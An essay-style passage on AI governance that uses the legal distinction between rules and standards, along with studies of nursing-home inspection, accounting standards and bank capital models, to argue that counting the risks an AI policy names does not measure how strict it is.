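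A case at OpenAI went much worse. In 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. Twelve OpenAI employees had reportedly flagged the suspect's ChatGPT conversations as a sign of imminent danger and recommended telling the police. The company allegedly rejected the recommendation and only banned the account, eight months before the attack. The suspect then continued planning it from a new account that OpenAI didn't detect.

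OpenAI initially said that the account had not met its threshold of a credible or imminent plan. After the shooting, its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised and promised to improve the company's procedures for notifying the police. OpenAI already had a rule that covered the suspect, and it applied that rule. The failures were the decision not to call the police and the ease of opening a new account, and adding categories to the usage policy would have fixed neither.

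These cases don't show how often each company catches violations, because the public hears mainly about the most serious ones. A fair comparison would require knowing how many violations occur, how many the company detects, and what happens to the users responsible. OpenAI regularly publishes reports on malicious uses it has stopped, but a large number of bans could result from either strict enforcement or many offenders.

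A category count reveals little about a major change in policy on military use. Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all moved away from bans on military applications, according to the Future of Life Institute. "Military and warfare" is one of 45 third-level categories, so removing it lowers a company's coverage by about two percentage points. A company that replaced a general ban with specific bans on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance could name more risks than before while allowing much more military work.

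Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model because of concerns about the two uses it still restricted, and lost the contract. But the company can't always tell what its military customers do. When journalists asked about the model's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children in Iran, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he didn't know how the military had used the system. He maintained that the use did not violate the company's red lines, because a human had made the final decision.

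## Rules and standards: why detail and severity are separate

OpenAI's 2025 usage policy forbids tailored advice that requires a licence unless a licensed professional is suitably involved. A customer can look up which advice requires a licence, because licensing laws settle that in advance. But the customer may not find out how much the professional has to do until OpenAI judges the case.

Lawyers call a norm a *rule* if lawmakers settle its content before people act, and a *standard* if a court or regulator settles its content afterwards. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, treats this difference in timing as the whole distinction. Kaplow (1997), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, gives an example from pollution law. A rule might list the hazardous substances that nobody may release into the water supply, while a standard might forbid releasing "hazardous" substances and leave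 a court to decide after a release whether the substance was hazardous.

OpenAI's policy combines rules and standards. The part about licences is still a rule, even though it now uses a general phrase instead of a list of named fields.

### Timing, detail and severity

Whether a law's content is decided before or after people act is separate from how detailed the law is. Kaplow disputes the assumption, which many writers make, that standards draw finer distinctions than rules because a judge who applies a standard can consider everything. In an ordinary dispute with modest stakes, the judge may look at only a few facts because nobody commissions extensive expert studies. A tax code, which is a set of rules, distinguishes far more situations than a jury would if asked what a person ought to pay.

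Rules and standards can therefore each be simple or complex. In *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983), Diver discusses several ways to decide when airline pilots must stop flying, based on an American regulation that retired them at 60. His examples fit Kaplow's two distinctions well.

| | Simple | Complex |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Nobody may fly a commercial aircraft after turning 60 | Nobody may fly who falls within certain tables, which combine age, experience, blood pressure, eyesight and other variables |
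| Standard | Nobody may fly who poses an unreasonable risk of an accident | Nobody may fly who poses an unreasonable risk, taking into consideration age, physical condition, mental alertness, skill and experience |

The lower row is approximate, since the complexity of a standard depends on what officials examine when they apply it.

A law's position in this table doesn't determine its severity, meaning how much conduct it rules out and what happens to people who break it. Changing the retirement age from 60 to 40 would ground far more pilots, and changing it to 85 would ground hardly any, but the rule would be just as simple. The complex rule could be lenient if its tables set limits that almost every pilot meets. A ban on pilots who pose "any avoidable risk" would be harsher than the simple standard without being longer. Legislators can also change the penalty, from a warning to a prison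 sentence, without changing the rest of the text.

Each of the four cells can therefore contain a mild or a severe law. The two simplest possible laws, "everything is allowed" and "nothing is allowed", are also the furthest apart in severity. Counting the grounds for disqualification would give the tables a high score and compulsory retirement at 40 a score of one.

Legal force, one component of strictness, also varies among similarly detailed AI policies. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* checks official definitions of general-purpose AI for six features, such as large scale and the ability to perform a variety of tasks. India, Japan, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates all score four out of six. But their most forceful documents are hard law in South Korea, soft law in Japan and the Emirates, and a strategy in India.

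### When a list is worth its cost

If detail doesn't determine severity, something else must explain why some laws are much longer than others, and Kaplow emphasises cost. Rules usually cost more to create, because lawmakers have to investigate situations before they arise. Standards usually cost more to use, because people have to work out what the law requires each time.

Let *F_r* be the cost of drafting a rule and *F_s* the cost of drafting a standard. Let *c_r* and *c_s* be the cost of applying each of them to one case. Over *n* cases, the rule costs *F_r + n × c_r* and the standard costs *F_s + n × c_s*. If the rule costs more to draft but less to apply, it is cheaper overall when:

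*n > (F_r − F_s) / (c_s − c_r)*

Suppose a rule on hiring software costs 2 million euros to draft and 1,000 euros per case to apply, while a standard costs 200,000 euros to draft and 10,000 euros per case. The rule costs 1.8 million euros more to draft but 9,000 euros less per case, so it is cheaper overall if there are more than 200 cases. With 50 cases, the rule costs 2.05 million euros and the standard 0.7 million. With 1,000 cases, the rule costs 3 million and the standard 10.2 million.

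A "case" here is any occasion when someone has to work out what the law requires. Most cases never reach a court, so a law that produces ten lawsuits a year may still produce thousands of cases in company legal departments.

Some standards may be cheaper to apply than rules. Korobkin's *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form* (2000) considers a manufacturer who wants to put waste in a landfill near people's homes. If the law allows "reasonable" disposal, the manufacturer may have to study the health risks, the neighbourhood and the cost of alternatives. But if the law only requires manufacturers to do what others in the business do, complying may be cheaper than reading a complicated rule.

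Rapid change in technology favours standards, because rules go out of date. In the example above, suppose legislators have to redraft the rule every year at full cost, while the standard lasts ten years. Drafting the rule then costs 20 million euros over the decade, and the break-even point rises from 200 cases to 2,200.

The same reasoning applies to each entry on a list. Suppose another entry costs 45,000 euros in research and negotiation, and saves 9,000 euros whenever the situation it describes comes up. It is worth adding if the situation will come up more than five times. A large country where forty kinds of dispute about hiring software come up every month has good reason to list all forty, while a small country where most of them come up once a decade might list three and leave the rest to a general clause. Both countries could forbid the same conduct and impose the same fines, because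 the size of the fine isn't part of the formula.

Diver's study of how four American agencies set civil penalties offers some evidence that the number of cases matters in practice. The agency with the most cases, the Mine Safety and Health Administration, had the clearest penalty rules. Four agencies are too few to prove much, but the pattern fits the cost argument.

He also expects large, divided bodies to prefer vague wording, because their members can agree on "unreasonable risk" more easily than on a number. A ministry might therefore write a longer list than a parliament would, even if the ministry wants a milder law.

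High stakes can also affect the form of a law, but not in a consistent direction. Diver expects policymakers to choose either very flexible or very intricate formulas when misclassifying people or conduct would be especially harmful. One legislature might respond to a serious danger with a single broad duty, and another with forty pages of tables.

### Rules that catch too much or too little

A rule is *over-inclusive* if it covers cases that its purpose gives no reason to cover, and *under-inclusive* if it misses cases that its purpose gives reason to cover. A rule that pilots must retire at 60 is both, because it grounds healthy 61-year-olds and lets a 50-year-old with a weak heart keep flying.

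Two American cases show how an over-inclusive rule can be harsh. Bodansky (2003), in *Rules and Standards in International Law*, calls them a common illustration of rules and standards. In *Baltimore & Ohio Railroad v. Goodman* (1927), a train killed a driver at a level crossing. Justice Holmes wrote that a driver who cannot be sure whether a train is dangerously near must stop and, if necessary, get out and look. In *Pokora v. Wabash Railway* (1934), parked railway wagons blocked the driver's view. Justice Cardozo pointed out that getting out would have been useless, since a train could arrive while the driver walked back to the car. The court rejected Holmes's rule in favour of reasonable caution.

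Holmes's rule was harder on drivers than Cardozo's standard, because a careful driver who stayed in the car could lose the right to compensation. A rule that drivers need only slow to 10 miles per hour would be just as precise but much milder, so the severity of Holmes's rule didn't come from its precision.

AI law has similar rules in its thresholds for computing power. Schuett and colleagues explain that the EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ training operations to identify general-purpose models with systemic risk, while the 2023 US executive order used 10²⁶. Each threshold is a single number, so the two are equally detailed, but the lower European one covers every model the American one covered and others too.

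Computing power is only a proxy for what a model can do, which is a proxy for risk. A harmless model may therefore exceed a compute threshold while a dangerous one stays below it. Schuett and colleagues accept thresholds as a first filter, followed by a risk assessment to determine whether the developer has further duties.

They also write that principles are "usually not over- or under-inclusive". This is true of a principle as written, since "pilots must be safe" covers exactly the pilots it should, but officials may misunderstand or misapply it. Diver makes this point about vague rules in general, and argues that making them clearer may only replace errors in applying the law with errors in writing it.

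### How courts read a list

Adding an item to a list can narrow a law. Courts in many countries presume that when a legislature names some things, it means to leave out similar things it doesn't name. If a law forbids discrimination by "hiring software, credit scoring and insurance pricing", a landlord who uses software to choose tenants can argue that the legislature left housing out. The landlord could not make that argument against a law that forbade discrimination by software in general.

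Drafters can add a catch-all clause to avoid this, but courts may read the clause narrowly because of the list. In *McBoyle v. United States* (1931), the US Supreme Court considered a law against taking stolen motor vehicles across state lines. The law named cars, trucks and motorcycles, and added "any other self-propelled vehicle not designed for running on rails". McBoyle had someone fly a stolen aeroplane from Illinois to Oklahoma. An aeroplane fits that description, but the court overturned his conviction, partly because it reasoned that such a careful list would have mentioned aircraft if Congress had meant to include them.

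The same could happen to an AI law that prohibits "discrimination, defamation, breaches of privacy and other harms". A company whose robot broke someone's arm could argue that "other harms" means only injuries to people's rights or reputation. A phrase such as "including but not limited to" would make this argument harder. Courts treat these principles as presumptions, so the law's purpose may still outweigh them.

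The length of a list therefore doesn't show how much a law covers. Each new entry raises the count by one. It extends the law if the list is closed, but if the list only illustrates a general duty, it may change nothing or may give defendants a new argument about what the legislature left out.

Some lists contain factors for a judge to consider instead of prohibited things. Korobkin discusses *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California*, in which the court decided when a contract may free a service provider from liability for its own negligence. The test was whether the clause violated public policy, and the court named six relevant characteristics. These characteristics give people some guidance, particularly when a contract has none of them. But the court didn't assign weights to them, so the list alone won't settle most disputes. Diver writes about the list of factors for pilots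 that such "laundry lists add relatively little transparency".

### How rules and standards blur

Some legal scholars doubt that the line between rules and standards is stable. Pierre Schlag, whose 1985 article begins with the two railway cases, argued that the usual arguments for each form are matched by opposing arguments for the other. For example, a rule that tells people what they may do also tells a dishonest person how far they can go.

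Korobkin describes how rules can turn into standards and standards into rules. A speed limit of 65 miles per hour is a rule. If judges sometimes excuse drivers who were avoiding an accident or taking a sick friend to hospital, it becomes less rule-like. If they excuse drivers often and unpredictably, the real law is closer to the standard "drive at a reasonable speed".

Standards can become rules through precedent. Suppose a law requires landlords to provide "habitable" flats, and a court decides that a particular flat without heating is not habitable. If later courts apply that decision to every unheated flat, the law now contains a rule about heating. After enough such decisions, landlords may have many detailed duties, although the statute still contains only the word "habitable". Korobkin nonetheless thinks we can usually tell rules from standards by asking whether specific facts, known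 in advance, decide the outcome.

A standard can also become more like a rule without any court decision. Kaplow notes that if everyone knows judges will rely on a recent government study of hazardous substances, the situation is almost the same as if the legislature had copied the study's results into the law. Companies would then face a detailed list that isn't in the statute, so a count of the statute's categories would leave it out.

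So reading a law isn't enough to establish how precise it is. Diver suggests asking a sample of people how the law applies to several imaginary situations. How much they agree with each other shows how clear the law is, how much they agree with the answers its author wanted shows how well it fits its purpose, and the time they need shows how easy it is to use. He admits that even these measures would be expensive proxies, but they come closer to measuring precision than counting words or categories does.

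### The best case for a link

Other things being equal, precise laws are likely to constrain people more than vague ones, because they are usually cheaper to enforce and leave less room for excuses. Diver expects pilots to obey the age limit more readily than a ban on "unreasonable risk", because they know when the limit applies to them and have little hope of evading it.

Cheaper enforcement could make a law a much stronger deterrent to companies that care only about money, even if the fine stays the same. Suppose a regulator has a budget of 1 million euros and 2,000 companies break the law. At the costs in the earlier example, it can pursue 1,000 of them under a rule, at 1,000 euros each, but only 100 under a standard, at 10,000 euros each. If the fine is 20,000 euros in both cases, the expected penalty is 10,000 euros under the rule and 1,000 euros under the standard.

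Detail may also be a sign of heavy penalties. Diver observes that lawmakers tend to define crimes precisely, and courts read criminal statutes narrowly to give people fair warning.

These arguments show that precision can make a law stricter, but they don't support measuring strictness by counting categories. A speed limit is easy to enforce because a camera can check a car's speed against a number, but adding thirty other traffic offences to the same statute wouldn't make speeding any easier to prove. With the same budget, the regulator might then have less money to pursue speeding. Diver warns that past some point, more detail may reduce compliance because people can no longer easily find or apply the provision that concerns them.

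A long text may also constrain only a few people. Kaplow imagines complicated rules on which routes drivers may take when carrying hazardous substances. Most drivers never carry them and will ignore the rules, while the few who carry them regularly will learn every detail.

The link between precision and punishment is weak for other reasons too. Lawmakers tend to be vague about the size of penalties even when they define offences precisely. They also tend to use vaguer terms for licences than for prohibitions, although refusing a licence can be one of a regulator's most severe actions. Staff of a US Senate committee, quoted by Diver, complained that the official who chartered national banks relied on vague standards and had "unbridled discretion". Being refused a charter under those standards could be worse for an applicant than facing a long list of fines.

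He adds that many regulators think imprecise rules deter people better when actual penalties are modest. A company that doesn't know where the line is may stay well back from it. Only field evidence can show how often these regulators are right.

The most serious problem is that a company can obey the words of a precise law and still defeat its purpose. *can we rely on law*, a forum post about AI governance, argues that precise thresholds give companies an incentive to find workarounds, which lawmakers then have to close with amendments. One of its examples is the American export control on computer chips with a "total processing performance" of 4,800 or more. The history of these controls fits the argument. After the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in 2022, Nvidia designed versions for the Chinese market with slower connections between chips, which put them outside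 the limits. The government tightened the limits a year later. The amended text was longer, but some of the added detail only restored restrictions that Nvidia had avoided.

Schuett and colleagues cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal as an example of companies gaming rules. Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that recognised official tests and reduced emissions only during them. This shows the danger of relying on a fixed test, since a precise one failed to detect the cheating. But it is a less convincing example of obeying the letter of the law, because American law expressly prohibited devices that defeat emissions controls. That prohibition was also precise, and it made the cheating easier to punish.

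Standards also have a weakness, which is that companies must act before they know exactly what will be required. *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information* (Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser, 2014) revises Kaplow's analysis by assuming that only companies know how much compliance costs them. Under a standard, the regulator learns about these costs from what companies do before it fixes the requirement. This can lead to a more sensible requirement, but companies that guess wrongly have to pay to adjust. A company that is large relative to its market can also act strategically to influence the requirement. For example, it might do very little safety testing so that thorough testing looks too expensive to require. This tactic can't influence a rule set in advance.

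Precision therefore tends to make a law stricter when officials can easily check compliance and the wording is hard to work around. A vague duty may be stricter when companies can predict the test and design their products to pass it, provided the regulator is competent enough to notice that they are doing so. None of these conditions depends on how many risks the law names.

### Applying the distinction to frontier AI

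Schuett and colleagues propose a way to decide how specific the requirements for frontier AI should be. They ask, for example, whether people understand the risk, whether anyone knows what behaviour would reduce it, and how often the requirement will need updating. They deliberately leave out how binding a requirement is and how governments enforce it, so their framework treats specificity separately from most of what makes a law strict.

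Legislation, agency regulations, and voluntary technical standards from bodies such as ISO can each fill in the details of a requirement. Requirements normally become more specific at each step down from legislation. An Act might require a model to be safe, a regulation might require certain tests, and a technical standard might describe how to run them. A count of categories therefore depends on which levels it covers. The legal importance of the lower levels also varies. EU law presumes that a company that follows certain officially commissioned technical standards meets the corresponding legal requirements, though the company may comply in another way.

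For now, they recommend mostly broad principles, because the risks are poorly understood and many safety practices are new. Their recommendations vary across the nine practices they consider. Lawmakers could already specify what information developers must report about their models. Requirements to prevent misuse should stay more abstract, because the best techniques are likely to change. Technical standards could, for example, set a goal for how well a model resists attempts to bypass its safeguards and let the developer choose the method.

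The oversight they recommend is strict. Developers might have to submit a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough, before deploying it. Regulators would need powers to investigate companies and correct their practices, and some might work permanently in the developers' offices. A law could establish all of this with "safe and secure" as its standard, without naming any particular risk.

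The phrase "safe and secure" might achieve little without capable regulators. Schuett and colleagues assume that regulators currently have limited expertise but can judge a company's safety practices more easily than they can write detailed rules. They therefore call on governments to build expertise urgently. Otherwise, a developer could interpret the phrase in its own favour, and the regulator might be unable to show that the interpretation was wrong. The problem that Kotowski and colleagues describe is more likely when there are so few frontier developers, because each is large enough to influence what the regulator comes to regard as normal.

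Schuett and colleagues recognise that companies' incentives don't match the public interest, but they are unsure whether this favours rules or principles, because companies that can't be trusted to interpret a principle may also look for loopholes in a rule. They add that if even one of their assumptions is open to dispute, an approach with more rules might be preferable.

They expect regulation to become more rule-based as good practices emerge. Under their plan, the number of named risks and measures would probably rise over time, even if regulators demanded no more of companies than before. American nuclear regulation moved in the opposite direction. It began with detailed requirements, which critics considered too burdensome and which failed to prevent the accident at Three Mile Island. From the 1990s, the regulator relied more on principles. The number of requirements might have fallen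 during that change, but that alone couldn't have shown whether nuclear plants had become freer to take risks.

Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, questions whether lawmakers should write detailed rules at all, arguing that fear of new technologies leads legislatures to replace long-standing legal principles with "bespoke but brittle rules". Dickinson is hostile to much technology regulation, but the argument also matters to people who want strict laws. If a new AI statute with twenty named risks displaced a general duty to avoid harm, companies could end up with fewer obligations than before.

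In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) wants lawmakers to pay more attention to the institutions that produce and apply rules. The proposals include registers of frontier models and of autonomous AI agents, which act on a user's behalf with little supervision. Kaplow's choice is between settling a law's content before people act and settling it afterwards. Under Hadfield's approach, the legislature can also create a body that keeps writing rules as the technology changes. A law that set up a register and barred unregistered models from the market could constrain developers more than a long list of recommendations, even if it named no risks.

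## What studies of detailed rules and broad standards found

In 1987, Australia began inspecting nursing homes against 31 broad standards. One required staff to respect residents' dignity, and another required a "homelike environment". Most American inspectors had to check more than a thousand federal and state regulations, many of them much narrower. If inspectors can apply only detailed rules consistently, the Americans should have agreed with each other more often than the Australians did.

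Braithwaite and Braithwaite (1995), in *The Politics of Legalism*, report the opposite, which they hadn't expected. When they began comparing countries, they were "rather embarrassed by the Australian standards" and told American regulators that Australia still had a lot of work to do on them.

### Fifty homes, each rated twice

Braithwaite and Braithwaite tested the Australian standards in 50 homes in New South Wales and Victoria. A government team, usually of two or three people, inspected each home while an experienced nurse inspected it independently. The study used 30 teams and two nurses. The nurse and the team could not discuss the standards during the visit. Each side then marked every standard as "met", "action required" or "urgent action required". Afterwards they compared their marks and could change them.

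Each home's total score is the sum of its 31 marks. The correlation between the raters' totals and the teams' totals was 0.93 before they conferred and 0.96 afterwards, where 1 is a perfect match. For "homelike environment", the raters and teams gave the same mark in 88% of homes before conferring and 94% afterwards.

Two sides can agree often by chance. If each independently marks 90% of homes as "met", both will do so in 81% of homes. But fewer than half of the homes met 12 of the 31 standards, and the raters and teams agreed about bad marks as often as about good ones. The raters had also tended to choose homes with problems, as the researchers had asked, because those homes offered more to disagree about.

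Directors of nursing, who run Australian nursing homes, mostly agreed with the inspectors. When 410 of them rated their own homes soon after an inspection, they gave more generous ratings, but their totals and the inspectors' had a correlation of 0.88.

Braithwaite and Braithwaite compare these results with three American studies, in which two teams inspected the same homes.

| Place | Homes | Time between inspections | Overlap in violations |
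|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin | 20 | 30.5 days on average | Both teams cited 8% of all violations |
| New York and Massachusetts | 13 | None | Both teams cited 58% of all violations |
| Tennessee | 21 | One day | The second team cited 25% of the regulations that the first team cited |

The delays probably don't explain the low overlap in Wisconsin and Tennessee. Homes tend to fix problems after an inspection, so the second team should have found fewer violations, but it found more in both states.

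The percentages in the table aren't directly comparable with the Australian ones, because they leave out every regulation that both teams passed. Suppose two teams check 500 regulations, each cites 20 violations, and five of these are the same. Together they cite 35 different violations, so the overlap is 5 out of 35, or 14%. But they give the same verdict on 470 of the 500 regulations, which is 94% agreement by the Australian method. The Australian inspectors agreed about failures as often as about passes, which is better evidence for their system.

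Researchers in Wisconsin wrote a measure of the quality of care with only 11 criteria and had five two-person teams use it in nine homes. Its reliability was 0.78, so American professionals could agree fairly well on how good a home was when they had a short list. This makes it less likely that American homes were simply harder to judge. In a later sample of 65 homes, the measure's correlation with the number of violations that government inspectors cited was only 0.12.

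### How a long list gives inspectors more discretion

Braithwaite and Braithwaite also watched 59 inspections in Australia and 44 in the United States. They concluded that American inspectors had far more regulations than they could check. Inspectors forgot some of them completely, and a team with a pharmacist would find pharmacy violations that a team without one would miss. One team passed a home on all the dietary regulations because its dietary problems looked too serious to examine in the time available. Two weeks later, a dietician failed the home on many of those regulations.

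American nursing home inspectors usually decided that something was wrong before looking for a regulation to cite. If staff restrained a resident without good reason, they might breach separate regulations on restraint, doctors' orders, residents' choices and freedom of movement. Inspectors could cite one of these or all four, depending partly on how hard they thought the home had been trying. A longer list of regulations therefore gave them more discretion. Coders of AI policies have a similar choice when one provision fits several categories.

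Australian teams could discuss the evidence for each of the 31 standards after a visit. They had to explain every mark to the home's managers, so if they had no evidence on a standard, they had to go back and get some. The leader of an American team ticked "met" for every regulation the team hadn't cited the home for violating, often without knowing whether anyone had checked it.

Australian inspectors dealt with vague wording in the standards by asking residents. One nursing-home chain complained that it served the same food in two homes but passed in only one of them. Braithwaite and Braithwaite see no inconsistency if residents liked the food in one home and disliked it in the other. Two inspectors can agree on whether residents are happy with the food even if they never agree on what good food is.

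They also blame the detailed procedures that American inspectors had to follow. Until 1990, inspectors had to choose residents at random, for example by taking every fifth name on a list. Some cheated by swapping the fifth and sixth names, either to include a neglected resident they had met on the way in or just to save time. Fixed procedures also helped managers prepare for inspections. If inspectors counted the residents at activities, staff could wheel in sleeping residents.

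In *Regulating Aged Care*, Braithwaite, Makkai and Braithwaite (2007) call this behaviour *ritualism*, meaning that people follow the prescribed procedure but lose sight of its purpose. After an inspection, one American home had to add goals to residents' care plans, and staff wrote goals such as "Smoke in room only 3 days a week".

This account is plausible, but the study can't show how much of the difference comes from the length of the list. Australia also had fewer fixed procedures and relied more on residents, and 93% of its directors of nursing had taken a course on the standards. Broad standards may work well only when the people who use them have learned to interpret them the same way.

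### Agreement and strictness

The Australian study compared ratings with those of a single rater instead of a second team. Braithwaite and Braithwaite think this reduced agreement, because one person misses more than two or three do. A more serious limitation is that the results show agreement only within each state, and their own fieldwork suggests that inspectors from different states disagreed a good deal. The American studies were small, and all of this evidence comes from one industry. Braithwaite and Braithwaite admit that their claim about the two countries "may simply not be true", though they would be surprised if it were wrong.

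Inspectors can also agree because they all miss the same things. To check whether residents controlled their own money, Australian inspectors asked how the home managed its accounts, looked at the paperwork and talked to residents and visitors. Two inspectors would usually give the same mark this way, but both could miss a fraud that an audit would have uncovered. American inspectors watched staff give out medicines and often found error rates of 10% or more, a problem that Australian inspectors missed in their initial inspections.

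Consistency is also different from strictness, since an inspector who passed every home would be perfectly consistent. Which country was stricter depended on the subject. American inspectors checked medicines more closely. But Braithwaite and Braithwaite judged that over 90% of the American homes they had seen would fail the Australian standard on restraint, while American inspectors usually passed homes where half the residents were tied up or sedated. Comparing the thousand American regulations with the 31 Australian standards by number alone would not reveal these differences.

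The study is strong evidence that inspectors can apply broad standards consistently. It does not show that broad standards usually produce more agreement than detailed rules, especially where inspectors have less training or less time to talk to each other.

### Accountants and the 75% line

Experiments can isolate the effect of a norm's wording better than a comparison of two countries can. Several involve accounting standards, the official norms for company accounts, which include both rules and standards in the lawyer's sense. *Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards* (Agoglia, Doupnik and Tsakumis, 2011) reports two experiments with chief financial officers. Under the less precise accounting standard, the officers agreed with each other more and were less likely to report aggressively, meaning in a way that flatters the company's results. A strong audit committee made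 aggressive reporting less likely only when the standard was precise.

Hunter, Rose and colleagues, in *Standard Precision and Aggressive Financial Reporting*, repeated part of this work with 135 senior finance staff from the United States and Bangladesh. Each had to decide how a fictitious company should record a lease. If the company treated it as a "capital lease", it would have to show a debt and would miss analysts' profit forecast. If it treated it as an "operating lease", it would meet the forecast. Half of the participants had a rule that a lease is a capital lease if it covers at least 75% of the asset's useful life. The others had a standard that used the words "major part" instead. (Both come from accounting standards that regulators have since replaced.)

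Even the precise version required some judgement. The lease ran for seven years, with an option to renew for an eighth, and the eighth year counted only if the renewal price was a bargain. If the asset lasted ten years, for example, the lease would cover either 70% or 80% of its life, and whether it crossed the threshold would depend on whether the price was judged a bargain.

Hunter and colleagues also varied the managers' incentives. Some participants read that the company paid its managers partly in shares they could sell at any time, and others that the managers had to hold the shares for at least five years. Participants marked their decision on a scale from 1 (definitely an operating lease) to 10 (definitely a capital lease). Under the vague standard, the average was 6.9 when managers could sell at any time and 5.1 when they had to hold their shares. Under the precise rule, the average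 was 0.8 higher when managers had to hold their shares, but that difference may have been chance. The vague standard therefore led to less flattering accounts when managers could sell at any time, and the precise rule did so when they had to wait.

The researchers expected this reversal. They thought staff under short-term pressure would worry about defending a flattering choice to auditors and regulators, while staff with long-term incentives would feel freer to use a vague standard to keep debt out of the accounts. Participants' answers to follow-up questions only partly support this explanation. Concern for the real economic nature of the lease helped explain the results, but fear of being second-guessed by regulators did not.

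The two versions may also have differed in severity. When Hunter and colleagues asked what percentage "major part" meant, participants who had worked with that phrase gave an average of 63%, below the 75% in the rule. A lower threshold covers more leases, so the vague standard may have been stricter for reasons unrelated to its vagueness. Adjusting for these answers didn't change the results, but the pattern was weaker when the researchers kept only the 26 people in the vague group who put the threshold between 70% and 80%.

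They describe another experiment, by Peytcheva (2018), that did not involve accounting. Participants had to classify the animal in a picture as a duck or a rabbit, and earned more for saying "rabbit". Whether the guidelines were detailed rules or broad principles made no difference when the picture was fairly clear. When it was ambiguous, fewer people said "rabbit" under the principles than under the rules.

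Companies have also changed their actual transactions to avoid an accounting rule. Hunter and colleagues note that after an American accounting standard required companies to put capital leases on their balance sheets, those that had relied heavily on such leases switched to operating leases. This is good evidence of avoidance, but it doesn't show what the companies would have done under a vague standard.

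### When naming the conduct helps

Some of the best evidence for detailed rules comes from *The effect of specific and general rules on ethical decisions* (Mulder, Jordan and Rink, 2015). Across five studies, specific rules led people to behave ethically more often than general rules did. The researchers attribute this to people finding it harder to rationalise an act that a rule names, and they ruled out greater fear of punishment as an explanation.

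An employer might tell staff "do not accept gifts from suppliers" or "avoid conflicts of interest". The results suggest that the first rule would do more than the second to stop people accepting gifts. But it might not stop someone from giving a contract to a cousin, because specific rules had no effect on conduct they didn't name. The effect of general rules depended less on the type of conduct.

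Combining a specific rule with a general one worked no better than the specific rule alone. Mulder and colleagues suggest that people use the specific rule to interpret the general one, much as the judges in *McBoyle* used a list of vehicles to interpret the catch-all clause that followed it. A legislature that adds a general duty to a long list may therefore gain less from the duty than it expects.

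These findings support naming the conduct that matters most. They may differ from the accounting results because a rule against gifts leaves little room for interpretation, while a 75% threshold can be avoided by staying just under it. Companies also have lawyers and accountants to look for gaps, so the results for individuals may not apply to them.

### Banks that estimated their own risk

Bank regulation offers a test with much more money at stake. Banks must fund part of their lending with shareholders' capital, which absorbs losses. A simple system sets a fixed capital requirement for each broad class of loan. A more complex one lets a bank use its own statistical models to estimate each borrower's chance of default, and requires less capital when those models make a loan look safer.

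Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022), in *The limits of model-based regulation*, used data on individual loans to study the introduction of the complex system in Germany and found that banks systematically underreported risk, and did so more when they had more to gain. In the paper's 2015 version, they estimated that the models understated actual default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. If a model predicted that 1% of borrowers would default, the true figure might be between 1.5% and 2%. Loans made under the complex system also had higher default rates.

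The complex system was meant to tie capital requirements more closely to risk, but banks used it to lower their requirements. Large banks also gained at the expense of small ones, which fits Braithwaite and Braithwaite's suspicion that detailed law favours those who can afford experts to find a way around it. However, the system also let banks supply the numbers that determined their own requirements. Equally detailed rules might have worked much better if regulators had estimated the risks themselves.

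In *Taking uncertainty seriously*, Aikman, Galesic and colleagues compared simple and complex ways of predicting which banks would fail, and found that simple indicators often did better in the global financial crisis. They also found that simple methods can sometimes be better for setting capital requirements, especially when data are limited or extreme losses are fairly common.

The simple bank indicators did well when researchers compared them with actual failures. A count of risk categories is also a simple indicator, but it would have to pass a similar test before this result could support using it, for example by predicting which AI laws make companies change their products.

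### Lawsuits over company accounts

Detailed rules could make lawsuits more or less common. A rule may give shareholders a "roadmap" by showing them exactly where a company went wrong, but it may protect a company that can show it followed the rule. Korobkin adds that, in economic theory, rules should lead more disputes to settle out of court, because both sides can predict what a judge would decide.

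Donelson, McInnis and Mergenthaler found in *Rules-Based Accounting Standards and Litigation* that detailed accounting rules were associated with fewer shareholder lawsuits but not with how the suits ended. According to the University of Iowa's *Study finds rules-based accounting standards shield firms from litigation* (2013), they examined 353 class actions from 1996 to 2005. In 189 of these, the company had corrected its earlier accounts. Such corrections were less likely to lead to a suit if they involved detailed rules. Mergenthaler's explanation is that a company can more easily present a breach of a complicated rule as an innocent mistake.

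Later work complicates this explanation. In *Fair Value Accounting Standards and Securities Litigation*, Ashraf, Donelson and colleagues (2025) studied standards that require companies to estimate the current value of what they own. These standards leave a lot to managers' judgement, yet companies that relied on them more were also less likely to be sued. Complexity could explain both results, since shareholders may struggle to prove bad intent whether the accounts involve intricate rules or difficult estimates. In *Explaining Rules-Based Characteristics in US GAAP*, Donelson, McInnis and Mergenthaler warn that researchers can't perfectly separate a standard's detail from its complexity or the complexity of the transactions it covers.

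If detail does protect companies from lawsuits, it makes a norm less strict in one respect, because a company that breaks the norm is less likely to face a penalty. Fewer lawsuits could also mean that companies break detailed rules less often, but that can't fully explain the results for corrected accounts, because those companies had already admitted a mistake.

### Results by outcome

| Outcome | Evidence for detailed rules | Evidence for broad standards |
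|---|---|---|
| Consistency | None in these studies | Australian inspectors agreed closely, and finance chiefs agreed more under a less precise accounting standard |
| Compliance | Specific rules worked better for the conduct they named, and the 75% rule did better under long-term incentives | General rules depended less on the type of conduct, and "major part" did better under short-term incentives |
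| Avoidance | None in these studies | Companies switched types of lease and banks lowered their risk estimates, although neither case had a vague standard for comparison |
| Litigation | Companies faced fewer lawsuits under detailed rules, which helps companies more than shareholders | Companies also faced fewer lawsuits under accounting standards that require more judgement |

Only the nursing-home research compares a short list with a very long one. Most of the other studies compare different ways of writing a norm on the same subject. For example, both versions of the lease test contain a single criterion, so they would get the same count even though accountants responded to them differently.

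## Laws that list risks: the European Union, China and the United States

A count of listed risks gives each entry one point, but entries can have very different legal effects in different AI laws. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans each practice it lists. China's requirements for generative AI list subjects on which companies have to test their models. Most of the entries that researchers found in the American executive order of 2023 were subjects for federal agencies to study or write guidance about.

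### Banned practices and high-risk uses in the AI Act

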